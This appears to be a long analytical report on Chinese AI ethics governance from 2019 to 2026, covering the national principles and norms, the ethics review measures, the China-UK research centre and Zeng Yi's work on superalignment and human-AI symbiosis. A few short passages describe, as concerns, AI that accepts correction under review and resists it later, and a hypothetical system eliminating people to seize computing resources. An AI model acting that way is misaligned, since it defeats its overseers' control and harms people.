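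Four of the seven had ties to BAAI. Huang and Zeng held posts there, and the two companies were its laboratory partners. Xue became head of Tsinghua's I-AIIG a year later. Through the committee, these people had a regular channel to the ministry and could draft policy for it without joining the civil service. This arrangement is common in China, where, as Singer and colleagues explain, academics are often the main conduits for policy ideas and advise senior leaders.

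The ministry was closely involved in the committee's work. In May 2019 the science minister, Wang Zhigang, said the committee was drafting principles to guide AI governance. When the committee published them, a ministry official, Zhang Xu, said they had gained consensus through online suggestion boxes, expert reviews and consultation, according to the Pakistani outlet Technology Times. *New principles in place for future AI growth*, a China Daily article (Zhang, 2019), presented them as a framework for scientists and lawmakers. CGTN called the committee the "AI branch" of the government, which overstates its position, since its task was to recommend policy.

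### The eight Governance Principles

Under the committee's first principle, harmony and friendliness, AI should promote human well-being and conform to human values, and its developers should respect human rights and safeguard "societal security". Under fairness and justice, the committee called for developers to remove bias at every stage, from collecting data to applying the finished product. The aims of inclusivity and sharing include green development, smaller gaps between regions, help for disadvantaged groups and the prevention of data monopolies. On privacy, the committee supported people's right to know and right to choose, and called for better ways to withdraw permission to use personal data.

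The fifth and most technical principle, on *anquan* and controllability, is that AI systems should become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable, until people can audit, supervise, trace and trust them. Shared responsibility requires an accountability mechanism that sets out the duties of developers, users and beneficiaries. Open collaboration includes work on an international framework for governing AI, "with full respect for each country's principles and practices". Agile governance, the last of the eight, means finding and dealing with risks as the technology develops.

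Some of these terms do not mean what a European reader might expect. MERICS warns that the reference to human rights does not imply support for liberal democratic values, and that "societal security" puts stability, as the Party defines it, above individual freedom. MERICS is suspicious even of harmony between people and machines, an idea Zeng had taken from Chinese philosophy, because in light of the 2017 plan it may indicate an intention to prepare society for more monitoring by AI.

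| Subject | Beijing AI Principles, May 2019 | Governance Principles, June 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Control | More robust, reliable and controllable systems | The same, plus a capability to assess and manage AI *anquan* |
| Personal data | Informed consent; revocation in unexpected circumstances | Right to know and choose; revocation without that condition |
| Monopolies | Open platforms to prevent them | Prevention of data and platform monopolies |
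| Employment | Caution about applications with huge effects on jobs | No mention |
| International rivalry | Avoid a "malicious AI race" | Dialogue and cooperation; no mention of a race |
| Future AI | Research on AGI and superintelligence; "strategic designs" | Research on the risks of more advanced AI |

The committee addressed long-term risk in one sentence at the end of the eighth principle, without naming "AGI", "superintelligence" or any other specific type of system. In the Chinese original (国家新一代人工智能治理专业委员会, 2019), it calls for continued research on the potential risks of "more advanced AI" in the future, so that AI always develops in a direction that benefits humanity. DigiChina's English version is slightly weaker, with "increasingly advanced AI" and "beneficial to society".

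Zeng is very unlikely to have overlooked the subject, given his 2018 study. The ministry probably preferred the vaguer wording, which would fit its vice minister's unenthusiastic remarks about strong AI that October.

### The Joint Pledge and Chen Xiaoping's committee

The industry ministry worked on AI ethics separately, through companies. On 31 May 2019, between the releases of the two sets of principles, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance released a draft Joint Pledge on self-discipline in developing and using AI. Members and the public had until 30 June to comment. The ministry's think tank had led a group of institutions in launching the alliance in October 2017, and DigiChina describes the alliance as "pseudo-official".

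DigiChina found the pledge relatively general, but thought that two of its phrases, "secure/safe and controllable" and "self-discipline", would help it fit into China's wider regulation of digital technology. Self-discipline means companies set limits for themselves before regulators do. The think tank behind the alliance later named companies as the main bodies for governing AI in the near term. That gave them a lot of freedom, and MERICS found in 2021 that few had turned their commitments into concrete procedures. Megvii was one of the few with its own ethics committee.

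Scientists had started even earlier, in 2018, when the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence (CAAI) appointed Chen Xiaoping to set up a committee on AI ethics and draft guidelines. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2019) calls CAAI the country's only state-level AI association. Chen, who directs the robotics laboratory at the University of Science and Technology of China, argued that guidelines also needed "operating mechanisms" to put them into effect, and he proposed a three-level system.

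The plan's top level is the basic mission of AI, which should stay the same for a long time. Ethical rules follow from the mission. The bottom level consists of compulsory codes for particular applications, including technical norms, product standards and industry regulation. For example, a mission to improve human life might lead to a rule against endangering the public, and then to a braking standard for driverless cars. Chen wanted the mission to be about maximising benefits, especially by solving large social problems such as population ageing, and not only about restricting what companies could deploy. AI leaders at Microsoft, the news app Jinri Toutiao and the Berggruen centre at Peking University were among the plan's supporters.

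Chen did not sit on the national committee, but his scheme fairly describes what China later built: principles in 2019, more detailed norms in 2021 and compulsory reviews from 2023. Officials could have arrived at this sequence without him, since the 2017 plan had already scheduled ethical norms first and a fuller body of law later.

### Human control in the 2021 Ethical Norms

In 2019 the national committee treated controllability as a quality that engineers should improve. On 25 September 2021 it issued a set of norms that added rights for the people who deal with AI. The norms have 25 articles, with six basic requirements and 18 specific ones for people who manage, develop, supply or use AI.

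One of the six basic requirements covers control. It gives people "fully autonomous decision-making rights", in the translation in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021). They can accept or reject a service that uses AI, and can withdraw from an interaction with AI or shut down an AI system at any time. The requirement also states that AI must be "always under human control".

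Another translation, *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) in AGORA, an online collection of AI policies, has "meaningful human control" and a right to "suspend" systems. The word "meaningful", familiar from debates about autonomous weapons, would rule out control by a supervisor who has a switch but lacks the time or information to use it sensibly. The committee did not explain in either version which humans hold these rights. The clause would not settle a disagreement between a passenger, a car maker and the police about when to stop a driverless car.

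Some of the requirements support the same idea. Under them, suppliers should monitor their systems, prepare for emergencies, be ready to help others intervene lawfully, and give users a simple way to leave a product's "AI mode". Developers should strengthen ethics review while they collect data and write algorithms, a requirement that anticipates the later rules.

The Norms have no equivalent of the 2019 sentence about more advanced AI. Under the Norms, managers are to study potential risks in general, and everyone should avoid underestimating or exaggerating ethical risks. The committee made itself responsible for explaining the Norms and guiding their use, but, as CSET points out, it specified no enforcement method or punishments.

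### The 2023 science ethics reviews

Enforceable rules came through regulation that covered all of science, including AI. The science ministry published draft opinions on science ethics in July 2021, two months before the committee issued its Norms. The general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the final version in March 2022, according to CSET's *Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics* (2025). Ten bodies then wrote detailed measures, which took effect on 1 December 2023. The bodies included the science ministry, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the science and technology committee of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

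CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025) cover experiments on people and animals, and other research that may endanger health, the environment or public order. An organisation that works on AI must have an ethics committee if its research touches sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including people from other organisations and specialists in fields such as ethics and law.

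When the committee reviews algorithms, models and systems, it checks that they are fair, just, transparent, reliable and controllable. Human control is thus reduced to one adjective in a list, without the rights to withdraw or to stop a system. A stronger safeguard is in the appendix, which names seven kinds of research that outside experts must examine after the organisation's own committee has approved them. Three of the seven are directly relevant to AI:

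- systems that merge people and computers and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health;
- algorithms and applications that can mobilise public opinion or channel social awareness;
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health.

The last category applies the idea of human control most directly, because a machine's autonomy in a dangerous setting is the reason for the additional review. The item on public opinion protects the state as much as the public, which illustrates the double meaning of *anquan*.

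Authorities can punish organisations and researchers who forge review documents, start work without approval or go beyond what a committee approved. The measures refer to other laws for the penalties. They also provide for civil liability for damage and criminal liability for crimes. Organisations investigate their own violations first, but a higher authority takes over if the organisation or its head is under suspicion.

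### The AI ethics review measures of 2026

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology opened a consultation on rules specifically for AI on 7 August 2025. It issued the final trial measures with other agencies on 20 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*. It announced them on 3 April, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026). The ten issuing bodies include the science ministry, the internet regulator, the central bank and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, but not the Central Military Commission's committee, which had signed the 2023 measures.

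Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* translates the measures in full. They apply to AI research and development in China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies are responsible for reviewing their own projects. Geopolitechs interprets this as requiring all of them to establish ethics committees. The duty may be narrower, because the relevant article refers back to the 2023 measures, which require committees only at organisations with research in sensitive areas.

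A project leader applies to the organisation's committee. If the organisation has no committee, or its committee lacks the expertise, the application goes to an outside "service centre", which local authorities and ministries may establish. A person without an employer must also use a centre. The application describes the algorithms, the sources of data, the tests and the expected users. It also includes an assessment of the ethical risks, a plan for emergencies and a signed promise to follow the rules.

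| Procedure | Who reviews | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| General | At least five committee members, or a service centre | 30 days after acceptance; longer in complex cases |
| Simplified, for everyday risks and minor changes | At least two members | The same |
| Expert re-examination, for high-risk work | A panel that a ministry or provincial authority organises | A further 30 days |
| Emergency | Committee or service centre | 72 hours; 36 hours for the stage before any expert re-examination |
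| Follow-up | Committee or service centre | Generally within 12 months; within 6 for high-risk work |

The reviewers can approve a project, ask for changes or reject it. An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal. Applicants need approval before they start work, because unapproved work is a violation under the 2023 measures, which still apply to anything the new measures don't cover. Reviewers can also suspend or end a project later if its risks change.

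The list of high-risk work has the same three AI categories as in 2023. Developers may skip the expert re-examination if their work already needs registration or approval under the rules on deepfakes, recommendation algorithms or generative AI, and ethical compliance is part of that process. In its explanation of the measures, the industry ministry describes this exemption as a way to reduce the burden on companies. The exemption could cover many of the chatbots that the public uses.

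The measures are least definite about sanctions. Authorities are to investigate violations and impose penalties under the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law, the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress and other legislation. SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development*, from a European project on standards in China, notes that the measures have no penalty structure of their own. A company therefore cannot tell from the measures alone what penalty it would face for skipping a review.

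The test of human control is more practical than before. Reviewers ask whether a system can cope with open environments, extreme situations and interference, whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" its basic operation, and whether the developers have plans for monitoring and emergencies. A committee can check much of this by asking for a demonstration, which it could not do with the 2021 requirement that AI always remain under human control.

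But the new test is also narrower. It concerns users and the basic operation of a system, and it does not protect against a model that accepts correction during a review and resists it later, a danger Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen described in 2021. Neither the review criteria nor the high-risk list mentions AGI or self-improvement. A laboratory that trains a very capable general-purpose model might need outside experts only because the model could influence public opinion. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, which introduces the 2025 draft, describes review as a way to prevent danger to human lives and to the social order under Party leadership.

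It is still unclear how strictly committees will apply the measures. In May 2026 the industry ministry began a pilot programme for AI ethics review and services in provincial-level regions that have national zones for AI innovation. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the risks that prompted the programme. Both arise with systems already in use.

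### How much the committee influenced the rules

The national committee wrote the 2019 Principles and issued the 2021 Norms, whose preamble describes them as a refinement of the Principles. Its part in the binding rules is much harder to establish. The 2023 measures cite the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress and the 2022 opinions as their basis, and the 2026 measures also cite the 2023 measures. Neither set mentions the committee's texts. The industry ministry's explanation gives a similar history but adds a Party meeting in July 2024. Under the 2023 measures, the science ministry must listen to a different body, the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission, on important questions of ethics review.

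The committee's parent, the science ministry, no longer leads on AI ethics. Under the 2026 measures, it coordinates the supervision of science ethics in general, but the industry ministry is responsible for AI ethics. The committee still existed in April 2025, when the Singapore Conference on AI listed Zeng as a member.

The wording overlaps considerably. Five of the six 2026 review criteria match basic requirements in the Norms: well-being, fairness, privacy, accountability, and controllability together with trustworthiness. The officials who drafted the measures may well have consulted the Norms. But the State Council called for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI in 2017, before the committee existed, and the committee took its phrase about assessing AI *anquan* almost word for word from the State Council's plan. The committee and the ministries could both have drawn on that plan.

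"Algorithmic exploitation" is a similar case. The 2026 measures require reviewers to check that developers have taken steps to prevent it, and Geopolitechs connects the term with ride-hailing and food delivery. Zeng criticised delivery software in 2020, but he drew on published reports, so officials could have learned of the problem without him.

Xue has the best-documented access to power of any committee member. Singer and colleagues call him an important external adviser to the State Council, which shows that leaders could hear his views but not that he shaped any particular clause. MERICS judged in 2021 that academics seemed to be gaining influence over AI governance, but left open how far they could change policy. Geopolitechs reported in 2025 that the industry ministry consulted companies, universities and research institutes while drafting the AI measures. Committee members may have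 been among those consulted, but Geopolitechs names none of them.

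## The China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance

In its 2019 principles, the national expert committee called for dialogue with other countries on how to govern AI. Less than five months later, Zeng Yi, a committee member, opened the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance (ChinUK) with the University of Cambridge. The centre's work consisted mainly of workshops, translations and one long paper, and its name seems to have dropped out of use by the end of 2022. But Zeng and his British partner kept working together, and in 2025 and 2026 they led two international reports on AI safety.

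### The launch, the people and the money

Zeng's institute, CASIA, founded the centre with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a Cambridge centre that studies the effects of AI. They launched it in Beijing on 4 November 2019, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *The Official Launch of ChinUK Centre for AI Ethics and Governance*. The philosopher Huw Price, who directed the centre with Zeng, exchanged copies of a memorandum of understanding with Liu Cheng-Lin, a vice-president of CASIA. The announcement describes the centre's aim as supporting exchanges and collaboration between scholars in the two countries. It gives no budget, staff numbers or end date.

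The two directors gave different reasons for the partnership. Zeng wanted to build bridges between "Eastern and Western perspectives" and spoke of a future symbiosis of people and AI, an idea from his own philosophy. Price's more practical reason was that he expected China to be a leader in AI, so its voice would matter in any global discussion of the technology.

Anthony Myers, head of digital and cyber policy at the British embassy, attended the ceremony for the British government, and Li Xiuquan, of a science ministry research centre on AI, attended for the Chinese government. BAAI sent a deputy director, and people from Peking University's philosophy department and the Berggruen Institute also attended. The officials' presence suggests that they approved of the centre, but it isn't evidence that they funded it.

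Price stepped down as co-director in 2021 and became honorary director. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, a programme director at the Leverhulme Centre, succeeded him as co-director. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance lists six collaborating fellows, all with posts elsewhere, including Duan Weiwen of CASS, the computer scientist Pascale Fung in Hong Kong and the philosopher Vincent Müller, then at Leeds. The Chinese side of the centre was largely Zeng's existing group. All six research fellows came from CASIA, and two of them, Lu Enmeng and Huangfu Cunqing, had written the 2018 comparison of AI principles with Zeng.

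Neither the centre's page nor the acknowledgements in its main paper lists a funder. CASIA and Cambridge probably paid their own researchers, which would have been enough to support the centre's work.

The centre's page lists seven joint activities between 2019 and 2021. The first, a workshop on trust between cultures, took place in July 2019, before the centre existed. In 2020 two Cambridge researchers gave talks on AI ethics in Asia and on fairness in machine learning, and Zeng and Price contributed to a policy dialogue between the Royal Society and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In 2021 Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh started a series of translations and organised another workshop. The list includes only one joint publication and no experiments or technical projects.

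By the 2021 workshop, the Chinese organiser was the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance at CASIA. The center's *Cross-Cultural Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) lists a lack of interest in appreciating other cultures as one of the obstacles. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Zeng chaired a third workshop in December 2022, according to *The 3rd International Workshop on Cross-cultural AI Ethics and Governance* (2023) from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). By then the organisers were introducing both men by their posts at other institutions.

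### The 2020 paper on barriers to cooperation

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) examines what prevents Europe and North America from cooperating with East Asia on AI. Three of its five authors worked at Cambridge, and the other two were Zeng and Liu Zhe, a philosopher at Peking University. The paper draws on the July 2019 workshop, which brought together scholars from Britain, mainland China, Hong Kong and Japan.

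They put mistrust first, especially between the United States and China. Political tension contributes to it, as does a belief that the two sides' philosophical traditions make their values irreconcilable. Several people at the workshop knew of meetings about Chinese AI that had excluded Chinese participants. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues also quote a US State Department official who in 2019 called China the first great-power competitor "that is not Caucasian".

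They doubted how far any alliance of scholars could change the conduct of the United States, China or the largest companies. Governments also have to decide which rules must be global and which can differ. Military AI needs international agreement, because a weapon that gives one country an advantage can make all countries less safe. Standards for medical AI may have to vary, because cultures weigh the trade-offs in health care differently. Language, distance and immigration rules make all of this harder.

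Their main claim is that misunderstanding undermines trust more, relative to real disagreement, than people usually suppose. They do not claim that it is the larger cause, and they support the argument with examples rather than measurements.

ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues dispute, for example, the assumption of many Western writers that China had lax controls on personal data. They point out that Chinese scholars had been writing about data privacy for years, and that the Ministry of Public Security had banned 100 apps in November 2019 for failing to meet its standards. Chinese observers, in turn, treated the United States as if it were the whole West and so overlooked how much European privacy law differs from American law.

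Social credit is another example. Scholars cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues found a collection of separate schemes, whereas Western reports often described a single system that would score all 1.4 billion Chinese citizens. According to these scholars, financial institutions issued most of the scores, and many measures targeted fraud or corruption in local government. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues still thought there were probably genuine reasons for concern.

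They also blame translation for some of the alarm about China's 2017 plan. They read its goal for 2030 as becoming "a primary AI innovation center of the world", but a widely used English version has "the world's primary AI innovation center". Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company, took this to mean that China would "dominate" AI industries. Chinese has no articles, so the original allows either reading. But the plan also set very large economic targets for 2030, so the softer translation changes its tone without making it much less ambitious.

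The overlap between the Beijing AI Principles and Western documents is the weakest example. Zeng drafted the Beijing principles after his 2018 study of mostly foreign ones, so the overlap partly reflects that study.

The second half of the argument deals with real disagreements. People can support the same rule for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an "overlapping consensus". Buddhists and Western liberals, for example, disagree about the individual's importance in the cosmos, but both can find grounds for human rights. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong had objected that norms chosen to suit everyone may have too little content to require anything. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues answer that a norm is stronger when several traditions justify it independently. That is reasonable for a norm that is already specific, but it does not show that negotiators will agree on one.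 They also cite the treaty banning nuclear weapons as an agreement between parties with different values, although the nuclear-armed states did not join it.

They argue that experts can influence governments, citing the arms control specialists who helped the United States and Russia cooperate during the Cold War and the scientists who coordinated protection of the ozone layer. ÓhÉigeartaigh made a similar comparison in Noema's *The Bumpy Road Toward Global AI Governance*, citing the Pugwash conferences, where American and Soviet scientists met throughout the Cold War. They also cite Google, which decided not to renew a Pentagon contract after more than 4,000 employees protested in 2018. Google needed its employees' work, which gave them much more leverage over the company than foreign scholars have over a Chinese or American ministry.

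Their recommendations are mostly things that universities can do without permission from a foreign ministry:

- research projects that need people from several cultures, such as comparing hopes and fears about AI;
- good translations of important papers and policies;
- major conferences that alternate between continents;
- joint programmes and exchanges for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers.

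The centre followed its own advice on translation and meetings, but its list of activities includes no exchange programme.

In a short passage on superintelligence, ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues wrote that superintelligent systems might cause a catastrophe, and that the need to align them with human values would make global agreement on shared values much more urgent. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, where practical agreement is usually enough.

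### Differences that translation cannot remove

Some disagreements about AI concern who holds power, and the two sides may understand each other well. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues accept that deep differences will remain over the relationship between the individual and the state and the links between civilian and military work. They leave a full analysis of power to later research. They also list the use of AI to track Uighurs, a Muslim minority in China, among the causes of mistrust, and people who distrust the Chinese government for that reason have not necessarily misunderstood anything.

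In *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), Fung, who was one of the centre's collaborating fellows, and Hubert Etienne compare the national committee's eight principles with the seven requirements of the European Union's expert group. Both documents support fairness, privacy, safety and transparency, but Fung and Etienne argue that these words have different meanings in each.

The European requirements are mostly conditions that an AI system must meet, while the Chinese principles are mostly goals to work towards, such as reducing discrimination "as much as possible" and continuing to improve transparency. The European group paid particular attention to people who might suffer discrimination because of their gender, ethnicity or disability. The Chinese committee said more about regional differences and upgrading industries.

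The sharpest contrast is over privacy. European rules protect personal data from both companies and the state, while Chinese rules, according to Fung and Etienne, protect it strictly from companies and leave the state full access. This weakens the example of the 100 banned apps, because the bans show that Chinese officials were willing to protect people from app developers, but not that people had any protection from the officials themselves.

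Fung and Etienne explain the difference mainly through culture and history. They connect Chinese trust in government with Confucian respect for the heads of family and state, and European distrust with the experience of totalitarianism. They cite surveys in which Chinese respondents were unusually positive about AI, including one from 2018 in which about 70% said they trusted it. But they report that Japan, which has a similar Confucian and Buddhist heritage, has low trust in government. They also describe Chinese media as mostly favourable to AI, in line with the national strategy. Some of the trust may therefore come from state control of information rather than Confucian tradition.

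They nevertheless conclude that the two sets of principles are "complementary" and that countries should adopt them together. They hope engineers can make this work, because engineers learn the same methods in China, Europe and the United States and already write international standards together. Such standards could work well for testing whether a system is reliable. On privacy, the two sides would still have to agree on whether the police may read the data, and they hold opposite positions.

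The 2020 argument is therefore stronger for social credit and translation than for privacy. Despite the objection, its advice to cooperate on selected problems is still reasonable if the governments' interests in those problems are compatible. Preventing accidents with very capable AI is plausibly one such problem, and it became the main subject of Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh's later work.

### AIR Net and the World Internet Conference reports

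In November 2025 the two men became co-chairs of the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance, or AIR Net, which operates under an alliance of science organisations in China's Belt and Road region. Twenty-two of the network's 30 expert members worked in mainland China or Hong Kong, and the rest included researchers from Germany, Brazil and Russia. Xue Lan and Müller, the former ChinUK fellow, joined the advisory board.

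AIR Net's founding statement, *The Role and Mission of Researchers in AI Development and Governance* (2025), gives researchers four roles: advancing science, guarding ethics, taking part in policy and listening to the public. It urges them to take a "neutral" perspective and to report ethical risks promptly, but it is too general to guide researchers whose government is the source of the risk.

Zeng and ÓhÉigeartaigh also lead the AI safety programme of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of China's official internet forum. The programme's contributors include Chinese technology companies, government think tanks and foreign academics. Everyone who drafted its two reports came from a Chinese institution, in many cases Zeng's, or from the Conference itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh's role shows that the partnership continued, but he may not agree with everything in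 the reports.

The first report, the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), divides the risks into three groups. The first group comes from rapid and unpredictable technical change, and the second from widespread use, abuse and crime. The third covers major global dangers, including the failure of critical infrastructure, loss of control over autonomous weapons and threats to human survival.

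The drafters proposed a system centred on the United Nations, with a network to monitor the most capable models, regular joint tests, and international rules for computing power, data and open-source algorithms. They looked for precedents in nuclear inspections, climate science and epidemic reporting. Their strongest proposal was an emergency mechanism through which countries could together suspend hazardous research, restrict funding or halt a dangerous deployment. The UN lacks the authority over AI to enforce such a mechanism against an unwilling government.

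The drafters were more one-sided about politics than ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues from Cambridge and Beijing, who had found misperceptions on both sides in 2020. The drafters criticised "technological blockades" and a zero-sum mindset among "some countries", referred to American export controls, and offered China's rules on labelling AI-generated content as a model for others.

The second report, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), is more concrete. It covers the most capable AI models and the systems built on them, and sorts their risks into five areas.

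| Risk area | Example in the 2026 report | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse and crime | Callers using AI-generated voices to impersonate senior US officials | Substantial harm, with incidents rising rapidly |
| Information integrity | A fake video in which an Irish presidential candidate appeared to withdraw | Substantial harm, reaching more people |
| Critical systems | Many banks depending on the same few AI suppliers | Increasing harm |
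| Social cognition and structure | Pupils scoring about 17% lower in exams after losing access to an AI tutor that gave answers, compared with pupils who never had AI | Limited harm so far, but it accumulates |
| Catastrophic and existential | Loss of control over superintelligence | Limited real-world evidence; potentially severe |

The drafters recommend matching the response to a harm's urgency and potential severity. They advise reacting quickly to fraud and monitoring effects on education over the long term. Where harm could be fast, widespread and hard to reverse, they say developers should test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, set thresholds in advance and keep the means to shut a system down.

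They also assessed how well 24 countries are prepared. Sixteen had relatively stable arrangements for setting standards, but only six had them for reporting incidents and near misses, and only five for controlling deployment. The assessment relies on public information, and many of its 130 detailed indicators record whether a law, guideline or report exists. A country could therefore score well for rules it seldom enforces.

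The report ends with five proposals. Countries and companies should make safety tests comparable, verify that developers keep their commitments, and share incident reports and respond to incidents jointly. They should also trace responsibility for AI agents and open models, and help poorer countries build their own capacity. The proposals no longer include the emergency suspension of research. The drafters write that humanity has no rigorous scientific guarantee that it can control superintelligence, and advise caution in researching, deploying and using it until adequate safety exists.

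In 2020 ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues hoped to build trust by correcting misunderstandings. By 2026 the programme's main tools were tests, records and outside checks, which are useful even between parties that distrust each other. Superintelligence had moved from a topic for future research to part of one of the five main risk areas.

The drafters avoided some of the hardest political questions. They acknowledged that military AI is an important part of safety but excluded it from the 2026 report. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues, however, had singled it out in 2020 as a subject on which countries especially needed to agree. Government surveillance is also not one of the five risk areas.

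## The Center for Long-term AI and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance

Zeng Yi founded or directs four organisations in Beijing that work on AI ethics and safety. Through them he has worked on how people could live with machines that equal or surpass them, a subject that the Beijing AI Principles covered in only one clause. He wants researchers to give such machines a sense of self and a capacity for empathy, and he expects people to change their values too. Since 2024 his group has also done more conventional safety work, including tests of commercial language models.

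### Four organisations and one research group

| Organisation | Active by | Zeng's post | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, at CASIA | 2021 | Director | Principles, workshops and translations |
| Center for Long-term AI | January 2023 | Founding director | AGI, superintelligence and "symbiosis" |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | September 2024 | Founding dean | Evaluations, safer models and policy |
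| Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment | January 2025 | Director | Research on superalignment |

CASIA's International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance continued the kind of work Zeng had done at BAAI. In September 2022, for example, it issued the *Principles on Artificial Intelligence for Biodiversity Conservation*. It also collected Chinese reactions to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter. The Center for Long-term AI studied more speculative questions, with some of the same people. Lu Enmeng, who had worked on Zeng's 2018 comparison of AI principles, was a research engineer at CASIA and a senior research fellow at the Center for Long-term AI.

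Beijing-AISI is closer to government. According to Liu Chao Lab, a research group at Beijing Normal University, it is a "new-type" research institution, like BAAI, and the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises it. Its job includes linking safety research with companies' self-regulation and government oversight. Beijing-AISI says it works with partners on evaluation systems and safe "foundational models", the large general models on which developers build products.

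Zeng was using the title of director by September 2024. In *Promoting Global AI Safety and Governance Capacity-building through International Cooperation* (2024), he called for countries to prepare together, through the United Nations, for catastrophic or existential risks from advanced AI. He was still the institute's dean in July 2026, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI*. Beijing-AISI is a city body, despite its name. DigiChina noticed that CnAISDA, the national network, left the institute off a list of members that included CASIA, although Zeng is among the network's leaders, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026).

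The Key Laboratory is named after superalignment, the alignment of systems more capable than the people who oversee them. It has the widest set of partners, with members from Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a brain-science laboratory at Beijing Normal University and the company Wenge Technology. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, the National Natural Science Foundation and a major science and technology project of the city of Beijing have funded some of the group's work on alignment.

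These organisations have different names and supervisors but largely the same staff. Of the 21 people who wrote Beijing-AISI's main evaluation in 2026, 20 also belonged to the Key Laboratory, 18 to Zeng's brain-inspired AI laboratory at CASIA and seven to the Center for Long-term AI. Counting the four separately would therefore overstate how many people in Beijing work on these questions.

Zeng also has unusually good access to officials. Responsible AI UK's *Professor Yi Zeng* lists expert posts for him at the UN, UNESCO and the World Health Organization, and a seat on the AI subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Ethics Commission. However, the rules on ethics review contain none of his ideas about machines with a self.

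### Why Zeng thinks a machine could be moral

Zeng starts from the view that today's AI processes information without understanding it, which he thinks makes it dangerous even when it follows instructions. In a Q&A after a November 2025 lecture, reported in Yenching Academy's *Zeng Yi*, he imagined telling a system to complete a huge calculation regardless of the consequences. The system might eliminate people to get their computing resources, because its instructions didn't specify that people mattered more than the calculation.

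*Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest version of his argument. It begins with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Zeng and colleagues consider this "very misleading" as a route to moral AI. Drawing on Wang Yangming, a Chinese philosopher who died in 1529, they argue that a model contains neither good nor evil before training, and that human data then puts both into it. Human feedback is supposed to teach the model to tell them apart, but in their view this requires understanding, which requires thinking, and only something with a self can think.

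They rely on Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" for the last step, which is the weakest. Descartes was showing that he could not doubt his own existence while he was thinking. It doesn't follow that engineers must build a self before a machine can think, or that a machine without one cannot behave well.

Their second argument is evolutionary and draws on the philosopher Patricia Churchland. Mammals that cared for their young left more descendants. Care then spread from offspring to mates, relatives and groups, helped by the distress of separation and the pleasure of company, and human morality grew out of it. Zeng and colleagues conclude that a moral machine needs three capacities that underlie this kind of care: self-awareness, theory of mind (the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel) and affective empathy (being moved by another's feelings).

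This is more persuasive, because it describes how moral creatures came about. But evolution also made mammals fight over food, rank and territory, and care most about their own relatives. Engineers would have to copy the care without the aggression or the favouritism towards relatives.

Zeng's slides, *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI*, arrange the capacities in order. A machine first perceives its own body and distinguishes itself from others. It then works out what others are thinking, shares their emotions and begins to help them. Moral intuition, moral reasoning and moral decisions come last. His group has tried to build some of the earlier capacities with "brain-inspired" networks, whose units exchange brief pulses much as nerve cells do. In 2017 it published work on a robot that recognised itself in a mirror, followed by a model of theory of mind in 2020 and a model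 of robot pain in 2022. In 2023 it reproduced the rubber hand illusion, in which a person comes to feel that a fake hand is their own.

Zeng wants researchers to start now, while people can still control AI, and compares the task to raising a child. He expects that if a system learns empathy while it is weak, it will keep that empathy and remember its early experience when it deals with less capable beings.

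### What "human-AI symbiosis" means

Zeng thinks AI could become a tool, a partner or an enemy, and he hopes it will be a partner. In 2020, he was already contrasting "human-centric" AI with a vision centred on ecology or even the cosmos. The Center for Long-term AI developed the idea in the *Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI* (2023), whose main drafters were Zeng, Lu and Sun Kang.

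They describe a future society with at least nine forms of life, including animals, plants and artificial versions of both. Its core members are AGI, superintelligence, digital copies of people, people as they are now, and people with technology such as brain implants. Today's AI, which the drafters call "machine intelligence", is not alive in this scheme and exists to serve the others. The drafters assume that AGI and superintelligence will be alive.

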